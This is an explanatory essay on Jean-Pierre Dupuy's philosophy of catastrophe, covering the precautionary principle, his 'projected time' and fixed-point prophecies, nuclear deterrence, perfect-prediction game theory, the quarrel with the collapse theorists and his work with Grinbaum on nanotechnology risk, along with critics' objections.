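# Jean-Pierre Dupuy's "enlightened doomsaying", from nanotechnology to AI risk

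## The precautionary principle and Dupuy's case against it

Jean-Pierre Dupuy (born 1941) is a French philosopher who writes about catastrophes such as nuclear war, climate change and technologies that escape control. He trained as an engineer at the École Polytechnique and the École des Mines. At Polytechnique he founded CREA, a research centre in applied epistemology, and ran it until 1999, according to the biographical note in Dupuy (2003), *Principe de précaution et de catastrophisme éclairé*. He has also taught at Stanford for decades. In the Stanford profile *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, he dates his work on catastrophe from 2001. He presented a first version of his argument on 1 March 2001 to a seminar on risk at the Commissariat général du Plan, the French government's planning agency, according to the catalogue note to the 2004 paperback of *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*. The book first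 came out in 2002, and an English translation, *How to Think About Catastrophe*, followed in 2022.

The French title means roughly "for an enlightened doomsaying". Enlightened doomsaying is Dupuy's doctrine that people should treat a catastrophe as fated so that they act to avert it. He arrives at this doctrine by rejecting the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of scientific certainty must not delay proportionate measures against grave or irreversible harm.

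### Jonas and the duty to foresee

Dupuy starts from a problem that the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) set out in *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973) and later in a book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*. The problem is that the effects of modern technology accumulate and may eventually destroy the conditions that made the technology possible. In the 1980 version of *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas concludes that knowledge becomes "a prime duty" and must match the scale of what people can now do. But engineers know how to build things whose effects no one knows enough to predict, and Jonas wants ethics to take that ignorance into account openly.

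In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a 2005 talk, Dupuy turns this into a contradiction. Because the stakes are so high, he argues, people have an absolute obligation to anticipate the consequences of their technological choices, but the processes they set off are too complex to anticipate. Philosophers widely accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. By that principle, people cannot have this obligation, yet Dupuy holds that they certainly do.

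Jonas's solution is to give the worst case priority. In *Living with Uncertainty*, an essay on nanotechnology, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) report his view that attaching probabilities to the outcomes has become "morally irresponsible" when so much is at stake, and that one has to look at the worst scenario and make sure it never happens. Since science will always fall short, Jonas also asks people to use their imagination and let themselves be frightened, an approach he called a heuristics of fear.

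### The principle and its defenders

French law is milder. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif au renforcement de la protection de l'environnement* (1995), known as the Barnier law, made the precautionary principle one of the principles of French environmental policy. Under the law, a lack of certainty, given current scientific and technical knowledge, is no reason to delay effective and proportionate measures against a risk of grave and irreversible environmental damage, provided their cost is economically acceptable. Dupuy mistakenly attributes this wording to the Maastricht treaty, which bases European environmental policy on the precautionary principle but does not define it. Dupuy and Grinbaum correctly attribute the wording to the Barnier law.

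The economist Olivier Godard has defended the precautionary principle for years, partly against people who consider themselves its supporters. Godard (1998) insisted that it is not, and cannot be, a rule of abstention. He gave his fullest defence in a 2002 lecture, printed in Godard and Lagadec's *Crises et précaution* (2003). In his account, precaution applies between ignorance, where nobody has even a hypothesis of harm, and proven risks, such as flooding or car accidents, which insurers can price and ordinary prevention can handle. Scientific suspicion between these limits ranges from a "what if" to a hypothesis that both theory and evidence support but nobody has yet proved.

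The measures also vary in severity. A government can keep watch, fund research, inform the public, tax, restrict, suspend or ban. Godard would match the severity of the measure to the plausibility of the hypothesis, the gravity of the harm, the level of safety the public authorities aim for, and the cost, including any benefits people would give up. Under the principle, governments act earlier than they used to. It does not require them to act more harshly the less they know, although Godard complains that much of the press and the public understood it that way during the mad cow crisis.

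Godard also thinks that Jonas cannot provide the principle's foundation. Jonas's rule forbids any action that might end humanity, whatever the benefits and however small the chance. The rule is useful only if some actions could end humanity and others could not, and if people can tell which are which. It would forbid nothing if no action could have that result, and it would give no basis for choosing between actions if all of them could, through some butterfly effect far in the future. But Jonas himself says that science cannot foresee the remote consequences of actions, so people would have to suspect every action, and the rule would be useless.

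This argument works against a rule that demands certainty that an action is harmless. It is less effective against a rule that covers only actions for which somebody can describe a credible path to ruin. But deciding whether a path is credible requires grading its plausibility, which is what Godard was asking for, so he gets most of what he wants either way.

The historical record is probably the best argument for the principle. Henry and Henry (2003), in *L'essence du principe de précaution*, argue that uncertain science can still be reliable enough to act on if an incomplete theory fits more than anecdotal evidence. Asbestos is their clearest case. In 1898, British factory inspectors found strong correlations between asbestos dust and lung disease, and suggested a cause, since the dust looked like tiny splinters of glass under the microscope. Findings from the French textile industry in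 1906 and experiments on rats in 1911 agreed. Researchers tied asbestos to lung cancer in the 1930s and to mesothelioma, an otherwise very rare cancer, in the 1950s. Governments took another forty years to act on these findings, and by then tens of thousands of people had fallen ill or died. Henry and Henry admit that hindsight helps in judging such a case. Still, a regulator following the Barnier wording in 1911 would have had enough evidence to start acting.

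Dupuy (2013), in *The Precautionary Principle and Enlightened Doomsaying*, grants that the precautionary principle responds to a real problem and denies only that it can solve that problem. Larrère (2003), in *Le principe de précaution et ses critiques*, finds two ideas in Jonas, controlling our own technical power over nature and the threat of catastrophe, and notes that later writers took them up separately. Dupuy kept the idea of catastrophe.

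### Is all uncertainty missing knowledge?

Dupuy first objects that the precautionary principle misdescribes the uncertainty people face. An official French report of 2000 had assigned "known" risks to prevention and "potential" risks to precaution. Dupuy sees in this the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes drew independently in 1921. In this sense, risk is what one can quantify from observed frequencies, as an insurer does with house fires, and uncertainty applies where there are no such frequencies.

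In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage removed much of the reason for Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains tomorrow than win the same prize if a fair coin lands heads evidently thinks the probability of rain is more than one half. Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had a definite probability for every event. These subjective probabilities need not be based on frequencies. For Knight, drawing from an urn of fifty black and fifty white balls is a risk, while drawing from an urn of a hundred black and white balls in an unknown mix is an uncertainty. Followers of Savage's approach are called Bayesians. A Bayesian who thinks every mix equally likely will average over the mixes, get a probability of one half for black, and bet on both urns in the same way.

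Once that is accepted, Dupuy says, nothing separates precaution from prevention, and the principle shrinks to a "glorified version" of cost-benefit analysis. He thinks the mistake lies in treating all uncertainty as epistemic, as a gap in somebody's knowledge that research could fill. Some of it, he argues, is objective:

- Ecosystems absorb a great deal of abuse and then, past a threshold, flip abruptly into another state. The alarm goes off when it is too late. Far from the threshold a cost-benefit analysis has nothing to put on the cost side, and close to it the analysis is meaningless, because the only sensible policy is not to cross.
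- In technical systems, positive feedback can amplify a small early fluctuation until it fixes the direction of the whole system. Nobody can tell beforehand which fluctuation it will be.
- A prediction that depends on future knowledge is impossible, since to have the knowledge now would make it present knowledge. If traders learned the date on which a bubble would burst, it would burst at once.

He adds that each great catastrophe is a singular event, with no series of similar cases before it. He also thinks the principle fails when applied to itself. Anyone who invokes it has to know that certainty is lacking, but people can be ignorant without knowing it, much as they don't notice the blind spot in their own eyes. They then cannot tell whether the principle applies.

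A Bayesian has a good answer to most of this. A subjective probability measures how strongly someone expects an event, so it can apply to an event that will happen once or never. Expected costs can also be calculated when there is a threshold. Suppose a lake will flip into a dead state after somewhere between 1 and 100 more tonnes of fertiliser, with each number equally likely, and that the flip would cost *L*. If the lake has survived so far, the expected cost of tonne number *n* is *L*/(101 − *n*): a hundredth of *L* for the first tonne, a fiftieth for the fifty-first and a tenth for the ninety-first. The expected cost is therefore above zero from the first tonne and rises as the danger does, even without a warning sign. Feedback requires assigning probabilities to many possible paths. The bubble argument rules out announcing the date of a crash, but not saying that one is likely within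 two years.

The answer doesn't give a reason to pick one probability over another. Savage's conditions require only consistency, and two consistent people may put the chance of the same disaster at one in ten and one in ten thousand. When the loss is enormous, the decision can depend on which number is used. Nor can anyone assign a probability to an outcome they have never thought of. Dupuy and his opponents are closer on this last point than they sound, since Godard says outright that the principle can do nothing about ignorance. They disagree about how many of the worst threats are ones nobody has thought of.

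Defenders of the principle can also reject Savage's view. Henry and Henry count uncertainty with objective probabilities as scientific certainty, and reserve the principle for cases that lack such probabilities. This is roughly Knight's distinction, and anyone who accepts it can still tell precaution from prevention.

### Bets and moral luck

Even knowing the exact probabilities would not satisfy Dupuy, because he thinks people don't judge grave choices as they judge bets. He asks the reader to imagine betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn in which two thirds of the balls are black and one third are white. The right bet is black, which wins two times in three. If the ball comes out white, the bet was still right, and one should bet on black again next time, because what one learns afterwards has no bearing on whether the bet was rational.

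Dupuy also considers a man who knowingly drinks too much at a party and drives home in the rain. He brakes late for a red light and skids just past the pedestrian crossing. He gets a fright if the crossing is empty, but if a child is on it, he kills the child. Dupuy observes that the law and ordinary morality judge these cases very differently, though the man made the same decision in both. The outcome matters even for a sober driver who has done nothing wrong. Philosophers call this moral luck. Dupuy's other example comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, whose "Gauguin" leaves his wife and children to paint in Tahiti. On Williams's view, only success could justify Gauguin's choice, and success is partly outside his control.

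Dupuy puts humanity in Gauguin's position. Humanity has staked its future on developing its powers, and only the outcome will show whether the choice was right. People cannot know in advance how the choice will be judged, but they can know that it will be judged by its outcome, so they should make sure that their descendants never have to say "too late".

One can accept everything about the driver and still resist the conclusion. He was exactly as reckless on the empty road as on the one with the child. It seems more natural to say that his decision was equally bad in both cases, and that he has more to answer for when the child dies, than to say that the decision got worse after he made it. Dupuy's sober driver supports this view, since nobody thinks he should have stayed at home. A standard that depends on the outcome also cannot help anyone choose, because the outcome isn't known yet.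 If Gauguin wants guidance before he sails, he has to ask how likely he is to become a great painter, which means weighing chances again. Dupuy (2010), in *Penser les événements extrêmes*, himself calls the concept of moral luck controversial.

The warning about "too late" is stronger than the argument for it, but it is a point about irreversibility, and the Barnier law already covers irreversible harm. Henry and Henry explain that such harm deserves special weight because nobody can correct course afterwards or use what they learn later. Economists call this lost flexibility option value. The prospect of losing it is a reason to hold back that a person can act on beforehand, without relying on moral luck.

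### Knowing without believing

Dupuy's main objection concerns belief, not probability. He argues that people often fail to act even when they know enough, because they do not believe what they know. The precautionary principle is based on the assumption that they fail to act because they don't know enough, but Dupuy calls uncertainty "at most an alibi".

His evidence is mostly historical. The philosopher Henri Bergson remembered that before August 1914 war had seemed to him "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". When it came, he was struck by how easily it became real. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy recalls how Primo Levi tried to explain why many European Jews refused to believe in industrial extermination even on the platform at Auschwitz-Birkenau. Levi quoted an old German adage that what is not morally possible cannot exist. Dupuy's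 main example is climate change, which scientists had made public more than twenty-five years before he wrote. Forecasts of warming by 2100 ranged from two to six degrees Celsius, but about half of that range came from not knowing what people would do about emissions. Dupuy finds it absurd to suggest that people fail to act because they don't know how they will act.

Successful prevention makes the problem worse. Prevention turns a possible harm into one that could have happened but did not. Because nothing happens when it works, people go back to thinking the disaster was never possible, and the effort looks wasted. Jonas had already defended the alarmists on this point, writing that "to have been wrong may have been their merit."

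Disbelief does not explain the delay over asbestos very well, since people who profit from delay can believe in a danger completely and still delay. Henry and Henry report that by 1918 insurance companies believed in the danger enough to refuse cover to exposed workers. Manufacturers then argued that better working conditions had reduced the exposure. Nobody knew by how much, but the authorities accepted the argument and the insurers resumed cover. Antibiotics in animal feed are a similar case. A British commission recommended banning three of them in 1968, and only farming circles and drug companies objected, but the recommendation was not adopted. It took thirty years for European ministers to ban four, two of which the commission had named.

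Mad cow disease fits Dupuy's argument better. For years, British officials were convinced that the disease could not cross to humans, a comfortable belief that nobody had properly tested. But they also limited their measures to avoid frightening consumers, which is a motive rather than a failure of belief. Dupuy himself mentions such motives, saying that experts keep quiet for fear of causing panic and that politicians look a few years ahead at most.

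The theory also depends on what "believing" means. If people count as believing in a catastrophe only when they act against it, then inaction proves disbelief by definition and the theory explains nothing. If belief is separate from action, it needs separate evidence, and Bergson's memories and Levi's adage are suggestive but a weak test.

Godard (2006), in *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme*, replies to both Jonas and Dupuy. He holds that precautionary measures are early, provisional and proportionate, and that the doctrines of catastrophe are internally inconsistent. One could add that the people who drafted the principle also saw that uncertainty could be used as an alibi, since the French text of the 1992 UN climate convention says that lack of scientific certainty must not serve as a "pretext" for delay. Removing that excuse is worthwhile, but a rule cannot make anyone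 believe in a disaster that has not happened yet. Dupuy thought people would need a different picture of time to believe in it, one in which the catastrophe already has its place in the future.

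## Dupuy's position: the catastrophe as a fixed future

The German Jewish philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992), who studied at Marburg with Jonas, liked to retell the story of the flood. In the version that Dupuy quotes in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Noah is tired of announcing a disaster that never comes and that nobody takes seriously. He puts on sackcloth and covers his head with ashes, which only a man mourning a child or a wife may do, and walks into the city. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah answers that many people have died, and that they are the dead. When they ask when this happened, he says, "Tomorrow." He explains that the day after tomorrow, the flood will be something that has been, and nobody will be left to mourn, so he has come to mourn tomorrow's dead today. He then goes home. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers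 to help him build an ark so that the prophecy "may become false", and a roofer soon joins them.

Noah's neighbours don't believe him when he forecasts a flood. When he speaks of the flood as if it had already happened, some of them start to build an ark. Dupuy wants a theory of time in which Noah's way of speaking makes sense.

### Two pictures of time

Dupuy calls the ordinary picture of time "occurring time", in which the past is fixed and the future branches like a decision tree. Prevention fits this picture easily, because people can act and events then take another branch. A warning in occurring time describes what would happen if nobody responded to it, so it is not strictly a prediction. Dupuy's example is Bison futé, the French service that tells drivers when and where to expect traffic jams. It describes what the roads would be like if nobody changed their plans, so that people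 will change them. For Dupuy, the drawback is that some branch always avoids the disaster, and people can assume they are on it.

In projected time, the future is fixed, and people's reactions to it help bring it about, so past and future form a loop. Anything that never happens is impossible. Prevention is therefore impossible, because a prevented disaster would be something possible that never happened.

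The loop does not require the present to cause the past. Shores, writing in Ankara, gives an example in *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022). If Shores were in New York now, Shores could not have been in Ankara a second ago, but a person's present location does not cause their earlier one. Philosophers call this relation counterfactual dependence, meaning that if one thing had been different, the other would have been different too. In projected time, the past depends counterfactually on the present, while the future stays the same whatever people do, as Oedipus met his fate despite every effort to avoid it. Present actions are still supposed to cause that future. Shores asks how they can if the future would have been the same without them, which seems a fair question.

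Dupuy does not claim that time really has this shape. In a 2013 talk that Shores quotes, he asks that a metaphysics be consistent and "not true, but useful", much as a physicist may choose a non-Euclidean geometry because it is convenient. So the tests of projected time are whether it is consistent and whether people who adopt it act better.

### Forecasts that come true after people hear them

Anyone who announces a fixed future has to allow for the audience's reaction. As an invented example, suppose that drivers avoid traffic, so when a radio station forecasts *N* cars on a road, 9,000 − 0.5*N* turn up. If the station forecasts 8,000 cars, only 5,000 come, and if it forecasts 4,000, then 7,000 come. The only forecast that comes true is 6,000, the solution of *N* = 9,000 − 0.5*N*. This is a fixed point, a predicted future that still comes true after people have heard the prediction and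 reacted to it.

Dupuy's favourite real example is French economic planning under Pierre Massé. The economist Roger Guesnerie wrote that the planners used consultation and research to find an image of the future that was attractive enough for people to want it and credible enough for them to bring it about. Dupuy points out that any utopia would qualify if the image didn't have to be credible.

A prophecy of doom works differently because it can prevent what it predicts, as in the story of Jonah. God orders Jonah to tell the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. Jonah runs away but eventually delivers the message, the people repent, and God spares them. On Dupuy's reading, Jonah fled because he foresaw this and did not want to be a false prophet. Jonas, in contrast, thought that a prophet of doom could be proud of having been wrong. *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'* (Childs,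 2025), a review of the English translation of Dupuy's 2002 book, lists a chapter subtitled "Jonah vs. Jonas".

Neither of the obvious announcements Jonah could make is a fixed point, because people's reaction to each would make it false. If he announces doom, people act and the city survives, but if he announces safety, nobody acts and the city falls. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), Dupuy describes the prophet's task as using the logic of self-fulfilling prophecy to solve a problem of self-defeating prophecy.

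Jonah could also have announced that the city would survive because its people would repent. That prophecy would come true if they responded by repenting, and Shores asks why Dupuy doesn't fix a future without the catastrophe. The risk is that people would hear that the city will survive and see no need to repent. Dupuy wants to keep the catastrophe in the predicted future so that it can frighten them.

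### A weight that is not a probability

In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy adapts Guesnerie's formula to say that people should have an image of the future catastrophic enough to repel them and credible enough to trigger the actions that would block it, "barring an accident". He gives the accident a very small weight, ε. The catastrophe remains in the future as this accident, so people fear it enough to prevent it, except for the remaining ε. If ε were zero, there would be no catastrophe in the future to fear, and the deterrent would vanish. He compares the fixed future to a quantum superposition of the catastrophe and its absence.

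In that 2005 talk Dupuy calls ε a probability, though of a quantum kind. By 2020 he denies that ε is a probability. He argues that probabilities apply to alternatives, to this *or* that, while a fixed future contains the catastrophe *and* its absence. In the introduction to *The War That Must Not Occur* (2023), he says the notion of probability has no validity here and refers instead to the "degree" of an outcome's future necessity.

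But ordinary probability can produce the same result without superposition or a fixed future. Suppose that people who hear there is no danger take no care, so disaster is certain, and that each percentage point of announced risk makes them careful enough to cut the real risk by 99 points, until it reaches zero. Announcing a risk of zero then produces a risk of 100 per cent, and announcing 2 per cent produces no risk. Announcing 1 per cent produces a risk of 1 per cent, so 1 per cent is the only fixed point, a forecast that is still true after people react to it. If someone rounds it down to zero, people take no care and disaster is certain.

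Dupuy's weight is also hard to interpret if it isn't a probability. He wants it to be as small as possible, and infinitesimal for a world nuclear war. If a smaller weight means that people should expect the catastrophe less, it is a probability. Otherwise, there is no obvious reason to prefer a small weight. The analogy with quantum mechanics is little help, because physicists use the weights of superposed states to calculate the probabilities of measurement results. Dupuy says he does not want to press the analogy. In the same 2020 essay he writes that complacent optimists raise the probability of a major catastrophe, so he seems to need the notion of probability too.

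His psychological argument is stronger. He argues that if a catastrophe is merely possible, its absence is possible too, so people will not be motivated enough to act. Many people may indeed treat a one per cent chance as no chance. Researchers could test that, but the finding would be about how people respond to small probabilities, and would not show that the future has no such probabilities.

Shores reconstructs another of Dupuy's devices for keeping the theory consistent. The prophet fixes a later moment, rather than the catastrophe itself, and says that the catastrophe will necessarily have happened by then. If that moment arrives and nothing has happened, Dupuy says that the prediction was true when the prophet made it and is false now, because the truth of statements about what is necessary depends on when someone makes them. This avoids a formal contradiction, but Shores wonders whether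 people must then start a new loop with a later date. After a few rounds they would have a record of predicted futures alongside a different actual one, which looks much like branching time. The prophet would also keep announcing a flood that never comes, as Noah does at the start of Anders's story.

### Nuclear deterrence as the template

Dupuy says that nuclear war gave him the template for projected time. A nuclear state deters attack by threatening to retaliate, but carrying out the threat after an attack would be suicidal. A rational government would not do it, and the attacker knows this. Dupuy (2021) points out in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* that nobody can learn from experience either. Criminal law deters partly because some people break it and others see them punished, whereas nuclear deterrence must not fail even once.

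The strategist Bernard Brodie and the philosopher David Lewis avoided the problem by leaving out intentions. In their view, called existential deterrence, the weapons deter by existing, because anyone can see that a confrontation might get out of hand. "You don't tangle with tigers," as Lewis put it. Brodie thought that deterrence worked well largely because people feared it might fail. Dupuy's ε makes the feared failure part of the future itself, where nuclear war is present as an accident and its presence keeps everyone careful.

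Dupuy cites near misses as evidence. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, said that humanity had come within inches of nuclear war twenty or thirty times and that "we lucked out". Dupuy suggests that these near misses may have protected people by keeping them from growing complacent. He recalls how shaken he was that his daughter had flown from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before the same flight disappeared at sea, and asks whether he would have felt the same if she had flown a month or a year earlier.

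That is believable, but a Bayesian would expect it too, since a near miss is evidence that the danger is larger than people thought. We also cannot use the record to distinguish protection from luck, because if one of the scares had ended in all-out war, there might be nobody left to study it. Dupuy also has doubts, because pure deterrence would require states to give up missile defense to reassure the enemy that they will not strike first, and armed forces have seldom accepted this.

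Dupuy also concludes that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an abomination, because if whatever can happen will happen, a state with the means to kill a billion people has "already, as it were, killed them". Unlike more ordinary reasons to condemn nuclear weapons, this one erases the difference between a state that uses them and a state that never does, which is the difference deterrence is supposed to preserve.

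### Perfect prediction and the trust game

Projected time has a precise version in game theory, which grew out of Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the player would take only that box.

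Two-boxers reason that the money is already there or it isn't, so taking both boxes always adds $1,000. One-boxers reason that if they took both, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty. In *Contingent free choice*, Fourny (2019) traces the disagreement to a single assumption. Both sides expect the prediction to be correct, but one-boxers think it would also have been correct had they chosen differently, while two-boxers think the prediction would have stayed the same and been wrong.

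Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, work out what happens when every player in a game reasons as a one-boxer. In their simplest example, Peter moves first and can stop the game or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate or betray him.

| Moves | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter stops | 0 | 0 |
| Peter trusts, Mary betrays | −1 | 2 |
| Peter trusts, Mary cooperates | 1 | 1 |

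The standard method, backward induction, starts from the last move. Mary prefers 2 to 1, so she would betray Peter. Peter foresees this and stops, because he prefers 0 to −1. Both get nothing, although both would have preferred (1,1).

Fourny and colleagues instead assume that both players know the outcome in advance, and ask which outcomes would still happen if they were known. If the known outcome were (−1,2), Peter would stop the game and that outcome would not happen, so the players can rule it out. Peter then has a choice between 0 from stopping and 1 from trusting, so he trusts. On her turn, Mary could still physically betray him, but she reasons as a one-boxer that if she were going to betray him, he would have foreseen it and she would not have had a turn. She cooperates, and the outcome is (1,1).

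The paper proves that, for a certain class of games, such an equilibrium always exists, is unique, and has a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning that no other outcome is better for both players. Dupuy had conjectured all three results in 2000. The proofs cover finite games without chance events, in which players move in turn, see every earlier move, and are never indifferent between two outcomes. The players must be rational and must take it as common knowledge that they predict one another perfectly. One player can still end up worse off than under backward induction.

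This result shows that people can reason consistently about a future they take as fixed, but it gives less support to enlightened doomsaying than one might hope. The proofs exclude chance, so they leave no room for the accident on which Dupuy's solution depends. The future that the players take as fixed is also a good one, and the bad outcome appears only in the reasoning that excludes it. Dupuy came close to this himself in 2020, when he wrote that doom should show only like a watermark in an announcement of good news. He compares it to the dissenting opinion that a court prints beside its judgment.

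The proofs also don't show that real publics behave like Peter and Mary. Fourny and colleagues note that prediction need not be perfect, as long as the players believe it is. But the result fails if even one player is a two-boxer. If Peter thinks there is a chance *q* that Mary reasons as a one-boxer, and that she will otherwise betray him, his average gain from trusting her is *q* − (1 − *q*), which is better than stopping only if *q* is above one half. People do keep promises in such situations, but they may do so out of habit, affection or concern for their reputation. Many public choices, such as how much to drive, also resemble simultaneous moves more than turns. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, extended the theory to simultaneous games and found that some of them have no such equilibrium.

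### Fatalism and the need for company

Building an ark may seem pointless if the flood is bound to come. Inference's *MAD Made World*, an essay on deterrence, concedes that few people make an effort to avoid the inevitable and that Noah's appeal may not be coherent. It answers that the fixed future contains both the escalation to nuclear war and its negation, so nothing forces anyone to launch. This answer depends on this superposition, which has the difficulties already described.

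Dupuy also replies that people can postpone a catastrophe that is bound to happen. In one book, which Shores quotes, he says that fate may forget about humanity for a very long time, "but not forever". The catastrophe still comes in the end, and people's efforts only delay it. This position is consistent, and it need not lead to despair, since people look after their health knowing that they will die. In the later *The War That Must Not Occur*, he says that people may be able to postpone the catastrophe forever, which means it may never happen. But in projected time whatever never happens is impossible, so a catastrophe postponed forever cannot have been necessary.

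Both versions are partly right, as simple arithmetic shows. With a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding disaster for a century is about 37 per cent, and over a long enough time disaster becomes practically certain. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and people halve it every year, their chance of avoiding disaster forever is about 98 per cent. So a possible catastrophe is bound to happen if the risk stays the same, but not if people keep reducing it fast enough.

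Shores also worries that enlightened doomsaying works only if most people adopt it. Dupuy says people must coordinate on a shared image of the future, but companies that profit from fossil fuels have little reason to join in, and some rich people would rather build bunkers. Seeing this could discourage everyone else. Shores reports two further objections from Benoît Pelopidas, that readers may simply hope for good luck and that people may need to have lived through a severe catastrophe before they fear one enough.

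Shores's alternative draws on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who kept the idea of a branching future and treated a present event, such as a sea battle, as a struggle between several possible outcomes. The painter Francis Bacon threw paint at a half-finished canvas and let the accident reorganise the picture. Shores suggests that campaigners could similarly disrupt the fossil fuel economy. When disaster is likely, making the outcome less certain is an improvement, and underdogs may fight harder if they think the future is open.

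Dupuy could answer that he never offered a plan for political action, and that people already coordinate on published forecasts of growth and inflation without agreeing about much else. Nor is there more evidence that Deleuze's picture motivates people than that Dupuy's does. Still, the objection shows a weakness in using nuclear war as the template. In an all-out nuclear war both sides lose, so the same image frightens both. Climate change does not threaten everyone equally, so an image of the future that repels most people may leave some of the most powerful unmoved.

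### The quarrel with the collapse theorists

Dupuy's most public dispute has been with people who took up part of his argument. In 2015 Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens published *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("How everything can collapse"). *Fin du monde et effondrement de soi* describes them as independent researchers and credits them with coining "collapsologie", the study of the collapse of industrial civilisation. Yves Cochet, a former French environment minister, went further in 2019. He called collapse certain by 2030, give or take a few years, and said people could change its course only marginally.

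Dupuy thinks the collapse theorists have a just cause but reason badly, confusing certainty, which concerns what people know, with necessity, which concerns events themselves. He complains that they attribute to him the idea, which he calls absurd, that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they are certain it will happen. He quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote that people who are certain of war help to bring it about, while those certain of peace grow careless and also end up at war. Dupuy also thinks the collapse theorists demoralise people and add to the panic. A critique in Sesame (2021) similarly objects to their premise that there is no real alternative to collapse, because such a story shapes what people then do.

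If that is right, announcing certain collapse *is* a fixed point, because people give up and the collapse happens. The people of Nineveh reacted to Jonah's prophecy in the opposite way. Whether a prophecy of doom defeats or fulfils itself therefore depends on how its audience reacts, and no theory of time can settle that in advance.

Other writers disagree about how far Dupuy's position is from that of the collapse theorists. In an interview published by IHU Unisinos (2020), Catherine Larrère groups Dupuy with Jonas, as someone who builds the catastrophe into projections of the future in order to avoid it, and treats the collapse theorists as a separate group. Declerck and Macraigne (2025), in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, argue that the dispute is largely unfounded. They find misunderstandings both in how Servigne and Stevens use Dupuy's work and in how he rejects theirs.

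Dupuy made the misreading easy. The subtitle of his 2002 book is *Quand l'impossible est certain* ("when the impossible is certain"), and a reader who believes that a catastrophe is bound to happen will naturally feel certain of it. But Dupuy wants the catastrophe to have the smallest possible weight in the future, whereas Cochet gives it nearly all of the weight. Declerck and Macraigne would rather start from Gaston Berger, the French founder of foresight studies, and use his distinction between events and situations to sketch another way of thinking about collapse.

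## Dupuy and Grinbaum's method for nanotechnology, and its critics

In 2004 and 2005, Dupuy and his co-author Alexei Grinbaum, a physicist and philosopher then at the École Polytechnique, tried to turn enlightened doomsaying into a method that scientists and officials could use. Their main case was nanotechnology, the engineering of structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across.

### Promises and fears

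Governments expected nanotechnology to change most industries. The European Commission's *Towards a European strategy for nanotechnology* (2004) promised applications that would affect "the life of every citizen". The US National Science Foundation forecast a market of $1 trillion by 2015. In *Les nanotechnologies* (2004), a report for the French government, Dupuy and Roure point out that the foundation had not published its method. The market shares they quote from the forecast, for computing, materials and the life sciences, add up to 106 per cent.

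Much of the excitement was about NBIC convergence, the expected merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. A 2002 report for the same foundation presented it as a way to improve human performance. American defence planners hoped it would give them tiny sensors, unmanned combat vehicles and links between brains and machines.

The most spectacular fear was of molecular assemblers, machines imagined by the American engineer Eric Drexler that would build products atom by atom. If they could also copy themselves, they might multiply out of control. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley accused Drexler of scaring children. He argued that nobody can simply push atoms together, because a reaction depends on chemical surroundings that simple robots cannot control. Drexler replied that enzymes in living cells do precise chemistry all the time.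 Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and Drexler responded that dry chemistry in a vacuum could work too. In a paper in *Nanotechnologies* (2004), a European Commission report of a workshop on risk, Dupuy calls the quarrel "a red herring". He argues that cells already manufacture molecules, so molecular manufacturing is feasible as soon as engineers treat the cell as a machine and tamper with it.

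Toxicologists had a less spectacular worry, that nanoparticles might be toxic. The experts at the workshop agreed unanimously that nobody could use a material's known toxicity in bulk to predict the harm its nanoparticles might do. Nanoparticles can enter the body through the lungs and the gut, and some can travel along a nerve from the nose to the brain. In one set of experiments, an estimated 60 billionths of a gram of tiny particles in polymer fumes caused severe lung damage in rats within hours, and most of the rats died. Those particles were not engineered, however, and the workshop report warns against drawing conclusions about humans from the result.

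### Losing control by design

Dupuy and Grinbaum argue that the new ethical problem in nanotechnology lies in the ideas that drive the field. They borrow Karl Popper's term "metaphysical research program" for the general assumptions about the world that guide scientists but that no experiment can test. The science writer Philip Ball had argued that nanotechnology raises no unprecedented ethical questions, since chemists have rearranged atoms for two centuries and questions about safety, fairness and military use come up in many fields. Dupuy agrees about the chemistry but thinks that NBIC convergence rests on a new idea of engineering, which he traces to a 1948 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann.

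Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had recently shown that a network of simplified neurons could compute any behaviour that people could describe unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann doubted that people could describe their most complex abilities this way. They can describe how to recognise a triangle, but the simplest description of the general ability to see visual analogies might be a description of the network that produces it. He also conjectured that systems below a certain threshold of complexity can only become less organised, while systems above it can become more complex. He expected the builders of systems above the threshold to be as helpless before them as people are before complex natural phenomena.

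Engineers usually start with a function and design a structure to perform it. Dupuy and Grinbaum say future engineers will instead set off self-organising processes and count it as success when they are "surprised by their own creations". People would then lose control of technology by design, not by accident or through terrorism. Dupuy and Grinbaum quote the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote in 1958 that scientists had begun setting off natural processes that would never occur without them and whose outcome nobody could predict.

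Their examples are much tamer than this. In 2003, researchers in Israel used DNA as a template to position carbon nanotubes in a transistor, and IBM made memory chips with a polymer that arranges itself into a pattern. Engineers find such materials useful because they arrange themselves in the same way each time. People can also use a process without much trouble even if it is hard to describe, as brewers did with yeast long before anyone understood cells.

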